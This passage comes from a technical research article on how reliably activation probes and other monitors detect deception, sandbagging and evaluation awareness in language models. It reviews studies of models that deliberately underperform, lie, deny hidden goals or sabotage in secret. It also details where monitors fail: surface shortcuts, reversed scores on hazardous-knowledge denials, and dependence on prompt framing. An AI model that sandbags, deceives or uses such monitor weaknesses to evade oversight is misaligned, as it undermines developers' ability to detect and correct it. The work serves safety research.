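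A model's writing style is consistent, so the mixed-model labels probably have a short code. To check, a researcher could take equal numbers of honest replies from the two models, label each reply with the model that wrote it, and compute the codelength of those labels. If 1,024 authorship labels took 150 bits and 1,024 sandbagging labels took 145, authorship could explain nearly all of the compression.

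Adding the identity of the model that wrote each text to the text baseline would be of limited help. If all of the sandbagging came from one model and all of the honest text from another, the baseline would predict every label, and the activations could not shorten the code any further. The researcher would learn only that the data can't answer the question. Same-model data was needed to show that this detector had almost no ability to recognise sandbagging. On that data, the codelength would probably be close to the uniform code's, although recall at one threshold isn't enough to be sure.

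The 2% figure doesn't apply to activation monitors, which may have access to information that an embedding of the finished text lacks. They are still subject to the same confound, since a model's activations can easily reflect whether a text is in the model's own style.

Lin and colleagues found a related problem in *trusted monitoring*, in which a model that developers trust rates how suspicious another model's output looks. Wrong answers tended to be rated as more suspicious (r = −0.66). Some of this is reasonable because sandbagging produces wrong answers, but such a monitor will also flag honest mistakes. A different method, based on whether a model behaves consistently across contexts, caught 67% of the sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate, which shows that sandbagging can be detected.

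Taylor and colleagues had the same problem when they trained activation probes on prompted sandbagging. They matched the benign prompt to the sandbagging prompt in length so that the probe couldn't learn from token position. They also kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the benign prompt and incorrectly with the sandbagging prompt. This filter makes it more likely that the model really was underperforming, but it also makes correctness a perfect predictor of the label, as the wording of the prompt already was. The labels would take the same number of bits to encode whether the probe had learned correctness or prompt wording.

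Taylor and colleagues also note that a model trained to sandbag may already do so before anyone prompts it to. Some of the benign examples would then be mislabeled. If 10% of labels were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would need 0.47 bits per label, and the compression ratio could not exceed about 2. A long code on such data might therefore reflect bad labels rather than a poor representation.

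Labels for small sets of hand-written prompts are especially easy to compress. Suppose a researcher writes 32 pairs of arithmetic questions. One version of each question includes a warning that developers will withhold the model if it does too well, and the other is phrased casually. If the receiver knows how the prompts are paired, the labels carry 32 bits. The first four pairs would take 4 bits and the other 28 might take 3 more, compressing the labels by a factor of 4.6. By Blier and Ollivier's counting argument, the chance of random labels having a code this short would be less than 1 in 30 million.

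That rules out luck, even with 32 pairs, but the probe could still be detecting the warning. A text feature for the warning would give an equally short code. Paraphrasing the warnings wouldn't fix this if the paraphrases still mention tests and consequences. The researcher would need prompts that include the warning but give the model a reason to do its best, and prompts that induce sandbagging in some other way.

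### Trigger words in monitors for harmful requests

The clearest evidence that activation probes pick up wording comes from monitors for harmful requests, which work the same way as deception monitors. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on seven language models' activations at the last token of a request. The classifiers were almost always more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same sources. A Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84% to 100%, usually above 95%.

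Wang and colleagues tested what the probes relied on by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new requests as benign. The table shows the probes' accuracy on requests from the AdvBench benchmark.

| Model | Original harmful requests | Harmless words, same structure | Harmless words, rephrased |
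|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three-quarters or more of the harmless requests that kept the original structure. Rephrasing the same content eliminated most of these false alarms, so the probes must have relied heavily on the phrasing of requests in harmful data sets. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40–80% of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

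Some of the damage may come from the edits themselves. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose words that look or sound like the originals, and their example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Requests like that are strange and still resemble the harmful version. Wang and colleagues also argue that the language models understand harm even though the probes don't, because the models classified requests almost perfectly when asked directly. But they report those results only for the original requests, so it isn't clear how the models would have done on the edited ones.

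The plain codelength for these labels would surely be short. A conditional codelength might mislead in a less obvious way. Suppose a word-count classifier is right 97% of the time and a probe is right 99.5% of the time, and both report their confidence accurately. By the end of training, they need about 0.19 and 0.05 bits per label. On 1,000 requests, the activations would seem to save well over 100 bits. That saving could come from the probe recognising sentence patterns that word counts miss, with no understanding of harm involved. (The word-count classifier would also have to be something other than Naive Bayes, which tends to be overconfident and would make the baseline's code too long.)

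In the three models that Wang and colleagues compared, the probe was already 94–98% accurate at the first layer on held-out requests from the same sources. The model has done little processing by that layer, so this accuracy is a reason for caution about what the probe detects.

Rebuilding the data would be more informative than improving the baseline. A researcher could add the edited requests to the training set with the label "benign", so that sentence structure no longer predicted the label. Lovering and colleagues would call these s-only examples, because the shortcut is present and the harm is absent. If the codelength were much higher than for a set of the same size without them, much of the original code's brevity must have come from the phrasing.

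### Evaluation awareness and the format of the prompt

Devbunova rebuilt the training set for an evaluation-awareness probe on Llama-3.1-8B so that a prompt's purpose and format vary separately. Standard training uses benchmark questions and casual user requests, where purpose and format always go together. The rebuilt set adds user requests that another language model rewrote as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test, which look like ordinary conversation. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that the probe classified as an evaluation.

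| Prompt | Correct answer | Standard training | Rebuilt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe responded to the rigid template rather than to formal language, and it did not respond to user requests rewritten in an academic tone. Devbunova concludes that the probe learns the underlying concept once the training data separate that concept from the format.

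That conclusion goes too far. Both kinds of ordinary request came from the same collection of user chats, while the evaluation prompts came from other data sets, so the rebuilt probe could have learned to distinguish the sources. The dialogue openings are the strongest reason for doubt, because the probe classified every one as an evaluation even though a single line of conversation gives the model hardly any reason to think it is being tested. The probe may have detected only the style of that data set, just as it may have detected the rewriting model's style in the reformatted requests. Devbunova does describe the dialogue openings as an approximation. Neither probe flagged any of the 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, which are also evaluations.

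For the standard data, a conditional codelength with the template as a baseline feature would expose the shortcut, since adding the activations would barely shorten the code. For the rebuilt data, the same calculation could be falsely reassuring. The template no longer predicts the label there, so adding the activations would save hundreds of bits, even if they supplied only the source of each prompt. Adding word counts to the baseline would probably remove much of that saving. A better test would draw evaluations and ordinary requests from several sources each, and keep some sources out of the training data.

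### How much depends on the framing

Other evaluation-awareness probes hold the task fixed and change only the text around it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* argues that its 16 matched pairs are unlikely to capture unrelated features, because the prompts in each pair differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. Noël's experiments show that this wording matters a lot.

Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and wrapped the same tasks in all of them. For each of the 36 pairs of an evaluation framing and an ordinary one, the probe direction is the average activation under the evaluation framing minus the average under the ordinary one. Noël then applied each direction to 400 separate prompts labeled "testing" or "deployment". As in earlier studies, the score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 across layers.

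Earlier studies had used this kind of score to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the answer depended on the framing. When Noël contrasted an evaluation framing that described a trial under human oversight with an agent halfway through a user's job, the score rose with model size (r = 0.94). The score fell with size when the contrast was a private everyday chat (r = −0.82) and showed no trend when it was a busy commercial service (r = −0.02). Over all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

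Correlations based on four models could easily be noise. Noël checked for this by splitting the 400 prompts in half and calculating every framing's trend on each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflect the framings and not the particular test prompts. The sign of the trend also varied with the framing in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

Noël found that differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. A much larger share came from how each model responded to each framing, so the models' ranking changed with the framing. In a separate analysis, unstated details of the procedure, such as which tokens to average over, accounted for 27.5%. The 0.8% comes from only four models in one family, and Noël warns that the exact sizes don't transfer to other families, although differences between models accounted for a small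 share in all three families.

The test prompts are also flawed because the "testing" prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier based on word counts separates them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words like "choices" for testing and "write" for deployment. Prompt length alone gives only 0.595. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used this set to choose its best probes.

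On prompts this different, even a meaningless direction does well. Noël took a published probe by Manek (2026), which averages the difference in activations between two answers to each of 204 questions, and flipped the sign of each difference at random:

d = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i), with each s_i equal to +1 or −1.

Here a_i and b_i are the activations for the two answers to question i. The random flips remove any consistent connection between the direction and evaluation, but these directions still reached 70–116% of the published scores, partly because the score takes the best of many layers and ignores the sign, so chance alone puts it well above zero. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, and the directions made with random flips averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format.

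A researcher could compute codelength on the 400 test prompts in two ways, and neither would detect the problem by itself. One is to train a new probe on the test labels block by block. This wouldn't use the framing, so the codelength would be the same for every framing. It would also be short, but it would measure how easily a probe can distinguish multiple-choice questions from user requests by their activations.

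The other way is to keep the published direction and fit only a scale and an offset to its scores. For the largest model, a score of 0.190 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69 once the sign is corrected. If the labels are balanced and the scores roughly normal, using this direction would save about 33 of the 400 bits, before counting the bits needed to learn the scale and offset. A direction with a score of 0.220 would save about 45. To see that the published direction is worthless, the researcher would also have to compute the code length for the random directions.

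Codelength on the framed prompts would be even less informative. Within one combination, every evaluation prompt contains the same framing text, so a probe could learn the label almost immediately. Noël found that a single task gave nearly the same direction as the full set (cosine 0.99, where 1 means identical). All 36 codes would therefore be about as short as the opening block allows. But directions from different combinations had an average cosine of only 0.37. If the sender transmitted the combinations one after another, each new framing would take extra bits unless the probe had already learned something that the framings share. Noël estimates that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all of them.

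## Transfer tests: which monitors keep working on new kinds of deception

A score on a single data set, including codelength, cannot reveal a shortcut that works throughout that data set, such as the framing text in Noël's experiments. The obvious alternative is a *transfer* test, in which a monitor is trained on one kind of deception and scored on another. A probe that has learned to recognise an instruction to lie should fail when the new lies are told without such an instruction.

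Transfer tests can also mislead. If two data sets share a shortcut, a monitor can pass by using the shortcut instead of detecting deception. A monitor that doesn't use a shortcut can still fail, for instance because the labels mean different things in the two data sets or the model represents the two kinds of lie differently.

### Transfer in bits

Codelength can also measure transfer. The sender and receiver both start with the finished probe, and the sender encodes the new labels with its probabilities. Suppose the probe always reports 95% confidence and is wrong on 40% of 200 new cases. Each of the 120 correct predictions takes 0.074 bits and each of the 80 wrong ones takes 4.32 bits, so the total is

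120 × 0.074 + 80 × 4.32 ≈ 355 bits.

Encoding the labels by guessing takes 200 bits. The probe is right more often than not, but its probabilities are much worse than a coin flip's. If its confidence had been 60% on every prediction, the labels would have taken 194 bits, so even perfect calibration would save only 6 bits over guessing.

Both totals are worth reporting. The first measures the monitor as it would be deployed. The second measures how much information the scores still carry, and it requires a few new labels to refit their scale and offset.

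AUROC doesn't depend on calibration, so it is closer to the second total. If the classes are balanced and the scores are roughly normal, an AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to about half a bit of information per label after refitting, and an AUROC of 0.70 to about a tenth of a bit. A drop from 0.93 to 0.70 therefore loses around four-fifths of the information, which is a larger loss than it looks from AUROC alone.

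### A transferable probe that the training labels don't select

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B using role-play scenarios. They then tested it on three out-of-distribution (OOD) data sets, meaning ones unlike the training data. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, but only 0.706 on the model's written reports about its trades and 0.606 on sandbagging.

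To find out why, they split the activations into *principal components*, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and kept the top 100. A probe trained on the new data with only these components did well, so the components held the information it needed. They then searched for a small set of components that would let a probe trained on role-play work on the new data. They added one component at a time, always the one that most improved AUROC on the new data, and stopped after 8 to 15.

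| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with the new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row is an upper bound because choosing the components required labels from the new data. But it still shows that a probe with about a dozen weights, all fitted to role-play, can transfer well.

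No simple property of the training data identified those components. Choosing the components with the most variance worked much worse on both of these data sets. Choosing those with the largest weights in the original probe gave about the same transfer as using all the activations, so the probe had been relying on components that didn't transfer. Even ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the new data failed on sandbagging, with an AUROC below 0.5.

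This result counts against the hope that simplicity selects the right feature. The transferable probe has a fairly short description, since specifying which 14 of the 100 components it uses takes about 55 bits. But there are more than 10^16 ways to choose 14 components, and each takes the same number of bits to specify. Only the labels can distinguish between these choices, and the role-play labels favoured components that transferred badly.

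The language model made its choices without labels from the new data (second row). For each component, it read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference would generalise. Its 19 choices closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on the insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. This is promising, but it comes from one model and one training set. The extra information came from the language model's prior knowledge of what deception means, which codelength does not take into account.

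### The effect of the training instruction

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested which training choices most affect transfer. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B using the same kind of instruction pairs as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, varying the wording of the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens.

The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on other deception data. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. (These shares depend on the range of options that the researchers tried, so a wilder set of facts might have mattered more.)

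Natarajan and colleagues didn't compute codelengths. The training labels again record only the instruction, so they would probably have had very short codes whatever the wording. Differences in codelength would then mostly reflect how differently the model represents the two prompts, and that doesn't predict which wording transfers.

They interpret the result as evidence that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. The result is also consistent with the probes detecting the instructions, because changing the instruction would change the probe in either case.

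These results suggest that, in practice, probes should be matched to particular kinds of deception. Across ten data sets, the default wording had a mean AUROC of 0.689 and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each data set raised the mean to 0.797. The largest gain was on a set of lies about known facts, where a pair of instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

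The 0.797 overstates how reliably matching a probe to the type of deception helps, because the researchers chose each winner by its score on the same test data. When they chose the winner on half of a data set and tested on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated test data for 16 types of deception and checked the probe designed for each type. That probe beat the default for 12 types but was among the best three probes for only 8.

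Probes trained and tested on the same data set reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so nearly all of these problems would have looked solved in an ordinary held-out test.

### When the scores reverse

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a benchmark that sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that the benchmark's detectors often failed when moved from one type of lie to another, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie.

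Moustafa and colleagues extended the benchmark with other training data and more kinds of probe. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four types of lie from Liars' Bench. The table gives AUROCs for probes at about two-thirds of the depth of Mistral Small 3.1. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the test data set. This probe uses the model's activations after the model is asked a follow-up question about whether it was deceptive.

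| Type of lie | Linear probe | Quadratic probe | Trained on the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

In the bottom row, the linear probe ranks an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie 87% of the time. Liars' Bench had already reported a score of 0.12 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, so the reversal isn't specific to Mistral. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. The probe might also have learned a shortcut, associating extra detail with lying. That would work for fabrications and exaggerations, which add claims, but it would reverse the ranking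 when a model leaves out information by denying that it knows it. Training on omissions alone worked best for this type of lie, which fits the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it.

A reversal like this makes the code much longer. At the default threshold, the linear probe caught almost none of these lies. If it gave each one a 5% probability of being a lie, encoding the labels for 100 lies would take 432 bits.

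The quadratic probe can use products of activations as well as single activations. It did worse than the linear probe on three of the four types, so the extra flexibility didn't help much with only 1,000 examples. More varied training data didn't help either, since the full mixture of lie types was never the best training set.

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, and that truth probes are much worse at detecting this than at detecting lies. A compression test on true and false statements wouldn't reveal that weakness, however good the compression.

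### Fast learning without transfer

Probes that learn quickly get shorter online codelengths, so it matters whether they also transfer better. The closest evidence comes from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), who worked with researchers at Anthropic. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. This differs from training a probe on frozen activations because fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

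The researchers collected lies in 12 settings, trained monitors on half of the lie types and tested them on the rest. On types included in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model whether there was a lie. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 training steps, or 400 examples, and the improvement did not carry over to other kinds of data. Combining data sets didn't improve transfer.

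A detector that learns most of what it will ever learn from 400 examples would have a short online code. Here, what the detector learned that quickly was mostly specific to the training settings. Detectors transferred between settings that were similar on the surface. One trained on cases where the model falsely denied being able to draw with text characters also caught deliberate underperformance at chess, where the model also pretends to be incapable. Training on factual lies, however, didn't help with role-play.

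Bad labels may explain part of the failure. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with access to the ground truth, and Hopkins and colleagues still don't fully trust the result. As with von Klinski and colleagues' persona replies, some of the "lies" may also have been sincere. The experiment shows that fast learning doesn't guarantee transfer, but it can't establish that learning speed is unrelated to transfer because it doesn't compare fast learners with slow ones.

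### More data and larger probes

The best transfer results come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained large probes on a large data set. It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including ordinary chats, tool use, social deception games and very long documents.

Most of these transcripts consist of an exchange in which the assistant was honest or deceptive, an added question such as "Did you respond truthfully just now?", and a supplied answer that is truthful or false. The four combinations are equally common in most families. In 39,250 transcripts, the final answer is stock text that appears under both labels. For example, "Yes, I was being straight with you" is true after an honest reply and false after a deceptive one, so a probe needs both the answer's wording and the earlier reply to get the label.

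They trained four kinds of probe. The figures below are for the largest Qwen3.5 model, with losses converted to bits. The first two losses are averages over six single-layer probes.

| Probe | Input | Parameters | Held-out loss per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token, six layers separately | 25 thousand | 0.49 bits |
| Small neural network | Last token, six layers separately | 6.3 million | 0.35 bits |
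| Covariance | All tokens of the last exchange, six layers together | 3.2 million | 0.10 bits |
| Axial (a small transformer) | All tokens of the last exchange, six layers together | 7.3 million | 0.07 bits |

The covariance probe has half as many parameters as the small neural network but a much lower loss, so the wider input probably matters more than the number of parameters.

The sevenfold difference in held-out loss poorly predicted which probe would transfer best. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the four probes on SHADE-Arena's AI agents, some of which pursue a secret side task. On the larger models except Kimi K3, the probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the two probes with wider inputs scored 0.98, the small network 0.94 and the linear probe 0.89. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe caught the most sabotage at a 1% false-alarm rate.

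More training data helped more consistently. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full training set raised average AUROC for all four probes on each of the three largest models, although three of the twelve gains were small enough to be noise. The gains ranged from 0.003 to 0.010 on the largest Qwen model, while the small network on Kimi K3 gained 0.175.

The best AUROC on SHADE-Arena, 0.987, is for individual steps and not whole episodes. Steps count as positive from the first act of sabotage onwards. The negatives are the earlier steps of the same episodes and every step of the honest ones. The sabotaging agent has a system prompt describing its secret task, which raises the usual worry that the probe is reading the prompt. For the largest Qwen model, the negatives are 11,021 honest steps and 5,875 steps before the sabotage began. A probe that detected only the prompt would get every comparison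 with an honest step right and half of the others, for an AUROC of

(11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875) / 16,896 ≈ 0.83.

The prompt alone can't explain the score of 0.987. A probe that also tracked how far the episode had progressed could score above 0.83, because sabotage always comes after the harmless steps of the same episode. Scoring the monitor only on steps from sabotage episodes, matched for position, would show whether it detects anything beyond the prompt and position.

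The larger probes had a clearer advantage in a test of answers that the models believed to be false. The researchers kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then told the model that the answer key gave a particular letter, sometimes its own answer and sometimes a different one. They counted it as deception if the model switched and argued for the new answer without mentioning the key. With the reasoning removed and thresholds set in advance, the axial probe caught 53–97% of these lies on all but the two smallest models, with false-alarm rates of 0–7%. The linear probe and the small network never caught more than 42%.

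A monitor's threshold can fail to transfer even when its ranking of answers does. On politically sensitive questions, the linear probe separated Kimi K3's false answers from its true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 when researchers compared its scores for a prefilled "Yes" and "No". When they used only the "Yes" score and a threshold from the training data, it caught 17% of the false answers, while the axial probe caught all of them with no false alarms. The linear probe's two results aren't exactly comparable because the scoring differs, but a codelength on the new labels would penalise a shift in the scores that AUROC ignores.

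### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two models that deny the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully, and the axial probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

Model identity alone could explain this result. Every false denial came from one model and every true denial from the other, so a probe that only distinguished the two models would score 1. Lin and colleagues' sandbagging detectors had the same confound, and codelength can't resolve it in either case.

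The probe could tell the two models apart even though its training didn't reward doing so, since it learned from the general training set and not from these denials. If fine-tuning happened to shift one model's activations along the probe's direction, all of that model's scores would move together.

A better test keeps the model fixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues had eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal, and asked each one about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. Within a single version, the AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, and seven of the eight were below 0.95, so the probe still works, but usually less well than you would expect from an AUROC of 0.995.

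One of the eight is a particularly good control and is also the source of the false denials in the two-model comparison. It promotes Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, only when a line in the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. It has no such goal with free users, so the same denial to them is true.

With enterprise users, the probe separated denials about Bird Labs from honest answers about other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. With free users, where both kinds of answer are true, its AUROC was 0.745. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 94% of the Bird Labs denials to enterprise users and 2% of those to free users. Model identity can't explain these results, because the weights are the same throughout. Customer type can't explain either AUROC, because it is the same for both kinds of answer within each comparison.

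Ideally the second AUROC would be 0.5. The extra 0.245 suggests that the topic of the question, or some trace of the goal in the weights, raises the score even when the denial is true. The probe might also be detecting that the model has something to conceal, rather than that it believes its answer is false. That would still be useful for a monitor to detect.

The worst score, 0.63, was for a version trained to get English maths questions wrong on purpose. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an earlier example of the model doing this. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal until it saw the example, which would make the original labels wrong. But the example also put a deliberately wrong answer in the visible text, which gave the probe new evidence regardless of what the model believed before.

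### Small probes and short codes

These transfer results give only limited support to the usual preference for small probes. Larger probes had little advantage over the linear one with 1,000 training examples. With 153,000, they usually did about as well as the linear probe, and sometimes much better.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison with Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe suggests that a probe's size and training data both affect its performance. On seven of the fine-tuned models, the older probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 and the axial probe 0.94. Linear probes on single layers, trained on the new data set, reached 0.74–0.86 at the four deeper layers, so the axial probe's larger architecture accounted for at least two-fifths of the gain. But in the main test, which removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the medians were nearly equal, at 0.90 for the linear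 probe and 0.91 for the axial probe.

Description length doesn't require a small probe either. What counts is the total number of bits, and a probe that takes longer to learn can earn that back with better predictions. From the losses in the table, the axial probe saves about 0.42 bits per label compared with an average single-layer linear probe. On 1,000 labels, that would justify at most 420 extra bits for learning the probe, even if it reached the same loss with so little data. On the full training set of 152,980 it justifies about 64,000. (The gap is probably too large, because the linear probe's loss was still falling at the highest learning rate the researchers tried.)

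A diverse data set can justify a model that takes more bits to describe for another reason. Suppose each family of transcripts has its own shortcut, which takes 100 bits to describe, while a rule that works in every family takes 1,500. If both predict the labels equally well, the shortcut gives the shorter code for a single family. With 28 families, a probe needs 28 shortcuts, or 2,800 bits, so the general rule gives the shorter code. The two are equal at 15 families. This switch depends on the number of families, rather than the number of labels as in the crossover formula, because each family adds another shortcut to describe.

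The evidence that variety has this effect is weaker than the argument for it. When Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the number of transcripts fixed and varied the number of families, adding families helped little. Most of the gains appeared with 6,000 transcripts, and they were mainly gains over using a single family. With 39,000 transcripts, going from 14 families to 28 changed AUROC by at most 0.005. Mixing lie types didn't improve results in the studies by Hopkins and colleagues or Moustafa and colleagues either.

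One possible reason is that variety helps only if it makes shortcuts fail. Most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' families already do this individually by putting the same answer under both labels, so there may have been few shortcuts left for additional families to rule out. And if one shortcut works in every family, adding families doesn't make its description any longer.

A researcher with several families can use codelength to measure transfer by holding out each family in turn, training a probe on all the others, and using it to encode the held-out family's labels. A shortcut that works in only one family then doesn't shorten the code, and if it predicts the wrong labels in the held-out family, encoding them takes more bits than guessing would. With 28 families, this requires only 28 training runs. The monitor is most likely to fail on the family with the longest code per label.
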